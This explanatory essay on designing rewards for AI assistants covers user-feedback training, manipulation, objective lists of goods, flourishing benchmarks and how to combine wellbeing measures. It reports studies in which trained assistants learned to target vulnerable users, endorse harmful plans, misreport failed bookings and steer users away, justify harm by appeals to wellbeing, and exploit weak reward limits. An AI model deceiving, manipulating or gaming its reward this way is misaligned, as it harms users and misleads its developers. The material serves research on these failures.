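Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether such incentives appear in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played users who wanted emotional support, help with bookings, advice on risky choices, or answers to political questions. These simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on those ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

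When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the assistant learned within a few rounds to give them. It supported plans that would hurt users, misreported failed bookings and agreed with extreme opinions. Models from another family did the same, including one more than three times as large.

Few real users seeking emotional support would reward such answers, so the researchers made only some of the users in that setting vulnerable. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the assistant learned to identify them from what they revealed about themselves and behaved badly only with them. It still did so when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

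An invented example shows why a developer could miss this. Suppose 98% of users give good answers an average rating of 0.8, while the vulnerable 2% rate good answers 0.3 and harmful ones 0.9. If the assistant gives harmful answers only to the vulnerable users, its overall average rises from 0.790 to 0.802. The gain is tiny, but the other users' ratings don't fall, so the reward includes no penalty to offset it.

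Two remedies had mixed results. Mixing in data from standard safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it did improve the assistant's scores on safety tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the assistant could still learn from borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

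Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant scored no worse on these tests than before training. Williams and colleagues also had it write out its reasoning, and it usually justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A developer therefore can't take such an appeal as evidence that an answer serves the user.

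The experiment used no real people, and the researchers designed its vulnerable users to reward harmful answers. In the emotional-support setting, the assistant mostly endorsed wishes that users already had. This shows that it can target people, but not that it can change what they want. The risky-advice setting comes closer to showing that, because undecided users became much more likely to act harmfully, though the researchers call the set-up unrealistic. A hired rater is probably harder to target than a user, because the assistant usually knows nothing about the rater.

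### Evidence from real users

The GPT-4o episode showed that user ratings can contribute to flattery in a real product, but it didn't show whether the model treated vulnerable people differently. Later evidence makes parts of the simulated result more plausible.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in very few conversations with Claude. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had confirmed, and acted on them by filing documents, moving house or ending relationships. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. The potential for harm was greater in conversations where the user seemed vulnerable, and about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the models, the users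 or people's decisions about when to leave a rating had changed, so the rise doesn't show that training on feedback was responsible.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot whose developers optimized it for engagement, partly with reward models trained on user traffic. The reward models scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons. But it won only 43.7% on internal traffic, and depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. That limit catches versions whose reward-model scores improve more than users' actual engagement. But if a version increased engagement by making users more dependent, the same tests would count it as an improvement.

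In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and Rogers (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them saw notices during the conversation that identified manipulative tactics and revealed the aim. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the view the model was promoting. Much of the model's influence seems to have depended on people being unaware of its tactics and aim.

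### How to tell manipulation from teaching

A good teacher also changes what people want, so a developer can't just penalize an assistant for every preference it changes. A preference counts as manipulated if it results from influence that bypasses or exploits the person's judgement. Four tests are meant to make this definition precise, but each has counterexamples.

We can't tell whether an influence was manipulative just by asking whether it bypassed the person's reasoning. *Constructive Alignment* points out that Aristotle thought moral education should shape children's desires through habit, and a child who learns to share before she can follow an argument for sharing hasn't been manipulated. An assistant can also manipulate users by giving them reasons, as the booking assistant did when it raised doubts about a trip to avoid admitting that the booking had failed.

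Concealment is easier to check. As the trial by Smith and colleagues suggests, a developer can tell some users what the assistant is doing and why, then measure how much it still influences them. Repeating the trial with honest advice would show whether the notices simply make people distrust everything. But a lot of worrying influence is open. Sharma and colleagues found users asking the assistant to "give me the script" for romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges, and copying what it wrote. And some concealment isn't manipulative, as when a teacher disguises arithmetic practice as a game.

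Later endorsement fails as a test in Bob's case, because a successful manipulator leaves people grateful. The users who kept their conspiracy theories would presumably pass it too. Pettigrew made this objection to a version of Sunstein's test for nudges that L. A. Paul co-wrote. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew would require people to approve both before and after the change.

Requiring people to endorse a change beforehand protects the original Bob, but it also keeps people from learning things they don't want to know. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Many believers would probably have refused an offer to weaken their belief, yet giving them good evidence isn't manipulation. Derek's case shows that people can also approve in advance of influence they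 will hate. Even approval both before and after isn't enough, because a man might ask an assistant to convince him that his mediocre novel is brilliant and thank it when it succeeds.

The tests fail in different cases, so they are more useful together. Suppose two women with a mild interest in cafés each talk to an assistant for three weeks, and both end up eager to open one. The first asked for help finding out whether the work would suit her, and the assistant suggested weekend shifts at a friend's café and went through the accounts with her. With the second, the assistant praised her baking every day and never mentioned her savings. Their final ratings may be identical, but the first woman asked for the influence and would be happy to read a description of it. The second would probably be upset to learn that the assistant praised her because praise kept her talking.

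Reviewers can check a sample of conversations in which the assistant changed a user's preference for false or missing facts, for methods that would stop working if the user knew about them, and for earlier statements about what she wanted. If they find a serious problem, the developer should leave her later approval out of the reward. The new preference may still be worth serving, since she now has it and may have good reasons for it.

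### Letting users decide how they may be influenced

Alice's first request was a wish about influence, because she asked the assistant to hold her to a decision. A wish like this is a meta-preference, a preference about how one's own preferences should change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes building such wishes into training as limits. The assistant would still try to raise R̂*, the estimate of how well the user fares, but only by means that respect five constraints:

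- **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** She should still support what happened when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence.** It shouldn't change her preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

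The limit on influence compares the user with how she would have developed under some baseline:

Σ_t d(E[θ_t | assistant], E[θ_t | baseline]) ≤ B,

where d measures the distance between two sets of preferences and B is the total allowed. A second limit applies to the gap at each step. Suppose a user's wish to open a café would go from 42 to 44 to 46 out of 100 over three weeks with an ordinary adviser, and from 48 to 58 to 72 with the assistant. The gaps are 6, 14 and 26, for a total of 46. A limit of 10 on each gap would stop the assistant in the second week.

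Distance is a crude measure, though, since telling her that the lease forbids cooking might cut her enthusiasm to 5 within a minute. The choice of baseline therefore matters. A good human adviser would also have read the lease, so the gap disappears if the adviser is the baseline. For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the assistant with a human tutor.

Some constraints are weak on their own. Believing Bob passes reflective endorsement because he is asked at the end, and an assistant could give Alice inner coherence by persuading her to stop caring about her health. Epistemic integrity protects both of them better, provided someone can establish the facts. The proposal avoids the paralysis of requiring every version of a person to agree, but only by adding value judgements. It selects five constraints and acknowledges that others are possible, so these are not yet users'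 own wishes about influence.

A developer could ask each user which kinds of influence she welcomes. She might welcome arguments about her business plans, want none about her religion, and ask for a monthly reminder of her original goal. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time. The user should be able to change these instructions at any time, but the assistant shouldn't be rewarded for persuading her to relax them. Scoring each conversation by the instructions in force when it began would prevent that within a conversation. The assistant could still influence her slowly over many conversations, so the developer should sometimes compare her current instructions with her first ones and ask her about the difference.

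### What each account can say against manipulation

If wellbeing is getting what one actually wants, it is hard to explain why the assistant's influence leaves Bob worse off, since his scores over ten steps total 800 with influence and 100 without. A defender of this view can refuse to add up the scores of two such different Bobs, but then needs another way to compare the two lives. A better reply is that most people want not to be manipulated, and Bob probably still wants this after being influenced. That desire is frustrated even if he doesn't know what happened to him. Whether it outweighs hundreds of satisfied desires depends on how strongly he holds it.

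Informed preferences give a firmer objection. If Bob knew that the theories were false and that the assistant had shown them to him to raise its score, he would probably want no more of them. This objection applies to most manipulation by deception, but it applies less well when the influence creates a taste that doesn't rest on a mistake. A lonely user who has come to crave an assistant's constant praise may know exactly how the craving arose and still want more, just as Brandt's alcoholic still wants a drink.

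On an objective-goods account, Bob has lost knowledge, and perhaps friends, however pleased he is. This is the only one of the three accounts on which he can be worse off even if the assistant frustrated none of his actual or informed desires. But it also gives an assistant a reason to trick Diana into exercising, if the account counts health as a good and doesn't count her control over her own life. Defenders of any of the accounts can add that manipulating people wrongs them even when it benefits them. A developer who accepts this should prohibit deception outright, because a reward for wellbeing would allow it whenever the expected benefit was large enough.

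## How to reward goods that do not depend on preference

A developer needs a list of things that are good for people whatever they prefer, and a way to score answers against that list. Without both, the reward would not reflect the knowledge Bob lost when the assistant turned him into a contented conspiracy theorist.

### Where the lists come from

Derek Parfit named the objective list theory in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His examples of good things included knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his examples of bad things included being betrayed, manipulated or deceived. He didn't defend a complete list, but the legal philosopher John Finnis did in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), which argues for seven basic goods, each worth having for its own sake.

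In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argues that such goods are all good because they develop human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, then knowledge belongs on the list of goods. This gives a developer a principled way to add or reject items, but only if people can agree on what human nature is. Human nature also seems to include bad traits such as envy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an objective list theorist can instead hold that each item is good in its own way, with no common explanation.

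Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are opportunities rather than achievements. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. When an assistant supplies a spreadsheet formula, a developer who rewards achieved knowledge gives it credit only if the user learns how the formula works. A developer who rewards the capability gives it full credit for offering to explain, even if the user declines.

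*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) turns another list into a test for language models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. The table lists the benchmark's seven dimensions alongside the goods that Finnis and Nussbaum chose.

| Good | Finnis | Nussbaum | Flourishing AI Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life | Life; bodily health; bodily integrity | Mental and physical health |
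| Other people | Sociability | Affiliation; emotions | Close social relationships |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | Senses, imagination and thought | – |
| Directing one's own life | Practical reasonableness | Practical reason; control over one's environment | – |
| Play | Play | Play | – |
| Beauty | Aesthetic experience | Part of senses, imagination and thought | – |
| Religion | Religion | Part of senses, imagination and thought | Faith and spirituality |
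| Money and property | – | Part of control over one's environment | Financial and material stability |
| Happiness | – | Part of senses, imagination and thought | Happiness and life satisfaction |
| Meaning | – | Part of practical reason | Meaning and purpose |
| Character | Part of practical reasonableness | – | Character and virtue |
| Nature | – | Other species | – |

All three lists include health and other people. The benchmark has no dimension for knowledge or directing one's own life, the goods most obviously at stake when someone asks an assistant for advice. Hilliard and colleagues test the model's factual accuracy, but this doesn't measure what the user learns.

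### The contented widower

A widower spends his evenings exchanging messages with a language model that he believes is a woman in another city, because the company that runs it hides the truth from him. He is happier than he has been for years. A hedonist sees nothing wrong as long as he keeps feeling that way. A desire theorist can say that he is badly off, because he wants a woman's affection and isn't getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that desire theories handle Nozick's experience machine the same way, since people want to write a great novel, not just feel as if they had.

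Now suppose the widower would happily carry on if he learned the truth. He has what he wants and would still want it if informed, so nothing is wrong on either preference account. A list theorist can still object that the company is deceiving him and that he has no companion who knows him. Someone who thinks he is doing fine won't be persuaded, and there may be no further argument to settle the disagreement.

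List theorists have a more general argument, which the encyclopedia traces to Aristotle. We usually want things because we think they are good, so our wanting them can't be what makes them good. The widower, for example, wanted company because he thought it worth having. The argument is less convincing for thirst, since a thirsty person seems able to want water without first judging it to be good.

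### From a list to a score

A developer can build a list of goods into training by turning it into a rubric with one criterion for each good. The result depends on how she combines the AI judge's scores. Suppose an answer scores 90 for relationships and 40 for knowledge. With equal weights, the average is 65. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 60 because it penalizes imbalance. If she requires at least 50 on every good, the answer fails because of its knowledge score.

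Hilliard and colleagues average scores across dimensions with geometric means, so that a high score in one dimension can't hide a low score in another. Their AI judges assess free-text answers with 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer is actionable. Each yes adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the total can range from −103 to 32.5. Negative totals become zero, and the rest are multiplied by 100/32.5, so a total of 26 becomes 80. Promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100 points, so an answer that does this scores zero whatever its other merits.

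A harmful answer scores zero, the same as a useless one. This is tolerable in a test, but it would be a bad training reward because the assistant would lose nothing by risking harm instead of declining to answer. An answer with a 10% chance of scoring 80 and a 90% chance of being harmful would score 8 on average, while declining would score 0. Anyone who adapts this scheme for training should keep negative totals instead of raising them to zero.

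### Two criteria and how to beat them

These criteria for knowledge and relationships are specific enough for an AI judge to apply. The judge should skip either one when it is irrelevant to the request.

| Score | Knowledge | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | States or confirms something false that matters to her decision | Sets her against the other person without good reason, or offers the assistant as a substitute |
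| 1 | Gives a correct conclusion without the main reason for it | Gives advice that would suit anybody |
| 2 | Gives the conclusion, the main reason and how certain it is, in terms she can follow | Suggests a specific step that fits what she has said about both people |

A judge that scores an assistant's explanation rather than the user's understanding can give full marks for knowledge when the user has learned nothing. Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the assistant writes 400 accurate words about kidneys and the strength of the evidence. She reads the first line, doesn't understand it, and takes the ibuprofen. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people who were shown more credible news likewise knew no more than anyone else.

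The relationships criterion fails more slowly. A user has quarrelled with her sister, and the assistant drafts a warm, specific message. When her sister answers, the assistant drafts the next one, and every draft deserves a score of 2. After forty drafts, the sisters are on good terms in their messages, but the user still can't talk to her sister without help.

Results from the Flourishing AI Benchmark suggest that AI judges are lenient. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 23% of the benchmark's factual health questions right, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. The judges gave its health advice 88 out of 100, against 92 for OpenAI's o3, which got 78% of the factual questions right. In personal finance, the small model got 26% right and scored 78 for its advice. Sensible general advice may need little expertise, so it may have deserved some of those marks.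 But a reward that barely separates it from o3 does little to train an assistant to be knowledgeable.

### What the benchmarks measure and who chose the items

When Hilliard and colleagues first tested 28 models in 2025, o3 scored highest at 72, and no model reached their target of 90 in every dimension. The organizers later cut the questions from 1,229 to 807 and rebalanced them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 scored 84 on the new set. Scores from before and after the change therefore aren't comparable. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) covers 36 models tested in June, of which four OpenAI models scored highest, at 83 to 84.

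Six of the seven dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose five because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He added financial stability because it helps sustain the others. The seventh, faith, came from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organizations, and the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. They cited Barna's finding that people with an active church life tend to flourish more broadly.

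That finding is a poor reason to make faith a separate dimension. If churchgoers have better health and more friends, then faith is a means to health and friendship, which the benchmark already counts. VanderWeele himself regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. A better reason, given by Hilliard and colleagues, is that many religious people see communion with God as central to a good life. Faith was o3's weakest dimension at 43, and leaving it out would raise the model's overall score from 72 to 78.

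A different group produced a different list. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* describes an October 2025 workshop at which 80 experts from more than 40 institutions worked on three areas: reasoning and agency, curiosity and learning, and emotional and social life. Knowledge and self-direction are central here but missing from Gloo's dimensions, and faith isn't among the three areas. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the project that followed, which has 809 criteria in 14 areas, 460 for behaviour to encourage and 349 for behaviour to avoid. Clinicians, teachers and others can propose more criteria.

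ImpactBench also tests whole conversations, in which a simulated user puts pressure on the model. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten models tested showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time but avoided the undesirable behaviour only 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning, where the rates were 45.9% and 16.3%, often because they did the student's thinking. In one conversation, a model first asked for the student's own ideas, then supplied a thesis, an outline and the complete essay. A judge who saw only the first reply would have marked it as good teaching.

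Both projects are weakest in their judging. In June, Gloo's Faith judge treated 39% of one model's answers on other subjects as relevant to faith, up from 24% in December, and Gloo doesn't know why. ImpactBench's AI judge matched the majority view of an outside expert panel in 83.3% of cases, but the experts often disagreed with each other, and on some criteria their agreement was barely above chance. The MIT researchers also warn that passing a criterion for supporting agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

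### Whether flourishing fits in one reward

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues that developers should train AI to support flourishing as well as to avoid harm. It treats hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and theories of virtue as complementary and does not choose among them. It concludes that flourishing "cannot be collapsed into a single reward signal" because reasonable people and cultures disagree about what it involves.

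They would score each quality separately and build reward models that can represent conflicts, such as between honesty and comfort, and adjust to the user's situation. They also want communities to set their own standards on top of a shared model. For instance, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. They object that when a developer's principles conflict, an AI judge resolves the conflict and nobody can see how.

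But training has to favour some answers over others. Suppose answer X scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.4 for comfort, and Y scores the reverse. Either training makes one of them more likely or it leaves them as they were. Separate scores put off the decision until somebody supplies weights, perhaps different ones for each user u:

r(answer, u) = Σ wᵢ(u) sᵢ(answer),

where sᵢ is the score for good i and wᵢ(u) is its weight for that user. Each user's assistant still answers to a single number. The argument in *Positive Alignment* therefore works against giving everyone the same weights, which is what most reward models do, but it doesn't show that a developer can avoid weighing goods altogether.

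Letting users set the weights also seems to make wellbeing depend on preference again. A list theorist can reply that a user's choice doesn't make friendship more valuable than money. On this view, the developer respects the choice because directing one's own life is itself a good, or because the user knows her circumstances better than the company does.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Peter Railton, who devised the ideal-advisor theory, objected in 1986 that something can't be good for a person if it doesn't engage her at all. Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint. Heathwood's carpenter, for example, finds intellectual work hollow, so a chemistry course would not benefit him, however valuable knowledge is in general.

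A list theorist can accept the carpenter's case as a drawback of her theory, since a theory may be elitist and still true. She can also point to people whose condition keeps them from responding to what is good for them. A woman with severe depression may feel nothing for her children, but few of us would conclude that her bond with them has stopped being good for her. Railton's requirement can allow for this, because it also counts what the woman would care about if she were rational and informed.

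Many philosophers prefer a hybrid account, in which a good benefits someone only if she also enjoys or wants it. A developer can write this as a product, s × e, where s is how well the answer serves the good and e, between 0 and 1, is how much the user cares about that good or would if informed. A superb chemistry lesson scores 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the carpenter, who doesn't care about chemistry and wouldn't if informed. The widower cares a great deal about companionship but has none, so his evenings score 0 × 1 = 0 for companionship. The hybrid matches Railton's verdict on the carpenter and the list theorist's on the widower, and both verdicts seem right.

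The hybrid works less well for people who have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. If e records only present wants, an assistant gets no reward for telling a tenant about a right she has never thought to claim. Counting informed wants doesn't help if hardship has changed what she cares about. For basic goods such as safety and food, a developer has good reason to drop e and reward the assistant for mentioning the option once.

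### Whether a list is one culture's

Skytland and colleagues provide a test of the objection that lists of goods reflect whoever wrote them. They kept the seven dimensions and the questions but had the AI judges apply a Christian understanding of each dimension. The average score of 20 models fell from 78 to 61, with drops of 31 points for faith, 21 for happiness and only 5 for health.

One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model answer suggested a therapist and a journal, and said that letting go of resentment helps the person who forgives. It scored low on the Christian rubric because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping. The preferred answer quoted Scripture and recommended prayer and perhaps a pastor. The answers differ partly in vocabulary, since both recommend forgiving, taking time and talking to somebody. But they also give different reasons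 for forgiving, and someone who isn't religious could reasonably resent the preferred answer.

Nussbaum words her capabilities in general terms so that each society can fill in the details. This suits a constitution better than a reward model, because a judge that has to score an answer about forgiveness can't leave the details open. A list theorist can fairly add that rewards based on preference also reflect a culture, that of the raters.

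In his 2020 paper, Gabriel looks for goals that people dispute less. He considers having AI pursue whatever a fully rational person would aim at, but sets this aside because philosophers can't agree on which aims are rational. He thinks wellbeing does better because most people accept some core elements of it. His list covers bodily needs such as health, food, shelter and safety, along with education, relationships, self-worth and autonomy. He adds that capability-based measures have won some acceptance across cultures.

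The small drop for health and the large one for faith fit Gabriel's view that people agree about some goods much more than others. But agreeing that two things are good doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. People can accept that shelter and autonomy both matter and still disagree about a woman who wants to stake her rent money on a café. Gabriel's core goods are better suited to setting a minimum, below which an answer counts as harmful, than to ranking the answers above it. He uses them similarly, treating harm to human interests as a rough boundary for acceptable AI. He doesn't think wellbeing is enough, because stealing may be in someone's interest, and he ends by asking which fair process could choose principles for AI.

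### Weighing one good against another

Finnis held that no common scale measures the basic goods. If he is right, a weighted sum of knowledge and friendship makes no more sense than adding a temperature to a distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from friends and family. People make such decisions, and some make them well, so the goods must be at least roughly comparable.

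A developer can make some comparisons without deciding how to weight the goods. If one answer beats another on every good, it wins under any set of positive weights, and she can train on that comparison with confidence. Where the goods conflict, she can calculate the weight at which the order changes and check whether reasonable people's weights fall on both sides of it. ImpactBench publishes separate results and lets readers apply their own weights, but someone training an assistant doesn't have that option.

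A geometric mean doesn't avoid choosing weights either. It rewards proportional gains, so a point counts for more in a dimension where the model scores low. With o3's scores of 43 for faith and 87 for character, one more point for faith raises the overall score about as much as two more for character. That ratio comes entirely from the model's current scores, not from a judgment that faith matters twice as much.

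### Paternalism and the place of autonomy

The most common fear about objective goods is that a company will use them to overrule its users. Many objective list theorists reply that autonomy is one of these goods, because living one's own life in an informed and reflective way is itself good for a person. An assistant that takes a decision away from someone therefore deprives her of something good, even if her decision would have turned out badly.

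If a reward model counts autonomy as one good in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in health or money can outweigh any loss of autonomy, so the assistant may still overrule the user. To prevent this, a developer has to set a minimum score for autonomy or forbid certain answers whatever they score.

Reward criteria should also distinguish respecting autonomy from promoting it. An assistant that withholds the café user's letter overrides her choice today, but its developer could say that it protects her choices next year, because she would have few if she went bankrupt. A criterion that rewards "keeping her options open" may therefore reward the refusal it was meant to prevent. "Leaves this decision to her" is much harder to interpret that way. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives another reason to be specific. It divides support for human agency into six behaviours, and a single autonomy score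 would have hidden its finding that Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but the least supportive on avoiding value manipulation.

Consent answers the charge of paternalism more directly, since a user who has asked for coaching has little reason to object to it. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one opt-in mode that serves long-term wellbeing. They observe that people trust mentors, coaches and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise distinguish guidance a user has authorized from goals someone else has imposed on her. But an optional mode doesn't settle how to reward answers to users who never switch it on, and those users may include the people who would gain most from it.

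### How the list ranks the café answers

For the café user, suppose a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on autonomy, meaning that it leaves the decision to her and helps her make it well, and gives a combined score for knowledge and financial security. Answer A, which praises the plan and writes the letter, gets 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for the rest. B, which writes the letter, names two risks and asks a question, gets 1 and 0.6. C, which withholds the letter until she has a budget, gets 0.2 and 0.8. The scores are invented. If autonomy has weight w and the other goods share the remainder, the totals are

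A = 0.1 + 0.7w

B = 0.6 + 0.4w

C = 0.8 − 0.6w.

| Weight of autonomy | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | C, B, A |
| 0.2 to 0.54 | B, C, A |
| Above 0.54 | B, A, C |

Answer B ranks above answer A at every weight because it does better on both scores. Answer C ranks first only if autonomy counts for less than a fifth of the total. Leaving autonomy off the list, as the Flourishing AI Benchmark's dimensions do, sets its weight w to zero and ranks C first, unless the judge marks the refusal as useless.

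The definition of autonomy matters as much as its weight, w. If the judge counts protecting the user's future options as autonomy and raises C's autonomy score to 0.7, C stays ahead of B until w reaches 0.4 and ahead of A until w reaches about 0.88. If the developer instead requires every answer to score at least 0.5 for leaving the decision to the user, that rule excludes C at any weight, and B ranks above A.

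## How to combine the accounts in one reward

A developer who finds some truth in all three accounts still needs a single ranking of answers for training. For the café user, stated preferences favour the praise in Answer A, informed preferences favour the letter with warnings in B, and a list of goods favours either B or the refusal in C, depending on how much weight autonomy gets. The developer can add up the accounts' scores, maximize one account's score within limits set by another, use different accounts for different tasks, or let the user choose a mode.

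### Adding up the scores

A weighted sum has the form

r(x, y) = w₁S(x, y) + w₂I(x, y) + w₃G(x, y),

where x is the request, y is the answer, and S, I and G are the answer's scores for stated preference, informed preference and objective goods. The weights add up to 1. A developer may use this formula because she thinks wellbeing has all three parts, or because she can't tell which account is right and wants to hedge.

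The weights mean little until the scores share a scale. A reward model trained on comparisons might put ordinary answers 2 points apart, while a rubric puts them 0.2 apart. With equal weights, the reward model's scores would then have ten times the rubric's influence. Dividing each score by its usual spread puts them on the same scale, but it assumes that a typical difference on one account matters as much as a typical difference on another.

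Suppose the three café answers get the invented scores below, from 0 to 1. The goods score covers knowledge and financial security, and autonomy has its own column so that it can serve as a limit. The informed scores come from averaged hindsight, without Yudkowsky's rule that a friend should act only on wishes the person would readily accept, so C scores higher than A there.

| Answer | Stated preference | Informed preference | Goods | Leaves the decision to her |
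|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: praise and the letter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B: the letter, two risks, one question | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C: no letter without a budget | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The next table applies two sets of weights, in the order stated, informed, goods, and then two limits.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 | A |
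| Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.70 | C |
| Highest stated preference, with goods at least 0.5 | Ruled out | 0.6 | 0.1 | B |
| Highest goods, with the decision left to her at least 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Ruled out | B |

The first two rules use the same scores but give different answers about whether to flatter the user or refuse her. More data about her wouldn't settle this, because the developers who chose the weights disagree about what matters. They would need fairly extreme views to disagree about B, though. It beats A whenever stated preference has less than 62.5% of the weight, and it beats C whenever goods have less than 60%, however the rest is divided. A developer can therefore train on B's wins over A and C with more confidence than on the order of A and C, which a small change from equal weights can reverse.

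Training with a weak penalty would magnify even A's lead of 0.06 under the first set of weights. Strong optimization also causes a problem because a weighted sum lets a gain on one account offset losses on the others at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, an answer that gains more than 0.3 in ratings can lose 0.2 on both other accounts and still get a higher total. Light training will seldom find such answers, but heavy training raises whichever score is easiest to raise, which is probably the rating, since praise is easy to give. The developer can limit the damage by counting each score only up to a cap. If stated preference counts only up to 0.7, A's total under the first set of weights falls from 0.70 to 0.56, below B's.

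### Setting limits

The developer can instead maximize one score among the answers that do well enough on another:

choose y to maximize S(x, y), subject to G(x, y) ≥ c.

No amount of praise can now make up for a low score for goods. But the developer still has to choose the limit, c. In the café case, A wins if c is 0.1 or less, B wins if it is between 0.1 and 0.6, and C wins if it is between 0.6 and 0.8. Any higher limit rules out every answer.

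Developers often train with a penalty in place of a strict limit, for example

S(x, y) − μ × max(0, c − G(x, y)),

where μ is the size of the penalty. This works only if μ is large enough. With c = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, Answer A loses 0.2 for falling short, which leaves it at 0.7, still ahead of B's 0.6. B wins once μ exceeds 0.75.

Even a strict limit fails under strong optimization. An answer earns nothing for exceeding the limit, so the assistant learns to do no more than meet it. It might write the café user three paragraphs of praise, then the letter, then a last line that mentions rent and savings. A judge could give that answer 0.5 for goods because it names two risks, and the user could give it 0.88 because she had stopped reading.

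Selecting for high reward also selects for answers that the judge wrongly passes. Suppose one answer in 200 breaks the limit but gets past the judge, and such answers always please users more than honest ones. A developer who samples four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a bad one about 2% of the time. This rises to 39% with 100 samples and 99% with 1,000, though the judge is equally accurate in all three cases. A limit that looks reliable in ordinary testing can therefore fail after heavy training, so the developer has to test it on answers that the training has selected.

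### Different accounts for different tasks

Many requests don't require combining the accounts. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as the objective for summaries, code and information retrieval. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is otherwise strongly critical of preference-based training, but it makes a similar allowance for shopping, travel planning and maths homework, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. It suggests learning a separate reward for each value and changing the weights with the context.

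The café message is a difficult case because it asks for both a letter and a verdict. A developer can score the letter by what the user says she wants and the verdict by what she would want if informed. This favours B, which writes the full letter and responds honestly to the request for a verdict. If a classifier labelled the whole message "writing help", the reward would favour A.

When the reward depends on the task, an assistant can earn a higher reward by changing the task. For example, if users rate writing help generously and advice is scored more strictly, training will favour turning requests for advice into drafting jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive. Classifying each conversation by the user's messages alone, before the assistant replies, removes the easiest way to exploit it, although the assistant can still influence what the user writes next.

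### A mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues would leave the default assistant as it is and add a mode that anyone can switch on, in which the user picks the assistant's role. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. If the assistant disagrees, it briefly explains why, citing her stated goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it or change modes. For the café user, the concierge would write the letter, and the coach would probably give something like Answer B with a harder question.

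The proposed training combines several of the methods above. It has separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, honest uncertainty and the user's agency, and their weights depend on the role. It also sets explicit limits on unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate and manipulation.

The reward should also reflect what happens later. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine reply on any one evening, but over several weeks such replies can put off an honest look at the relationship, and no rating of a single reply would show it. They propose three kinds of signal:

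- **Markers in a single reply**, such as whether it helps her tolerate uncertainty or keeps sympathy separate from agreement. These are cheap, but psychologists would have to check that they predict anything that matters.
- **A model that predicts the eventual outcome** from a conversation in progress.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations**, preferring those that ended in less regret or more clarity. These cost the most, because someone has to collect the outcomes.

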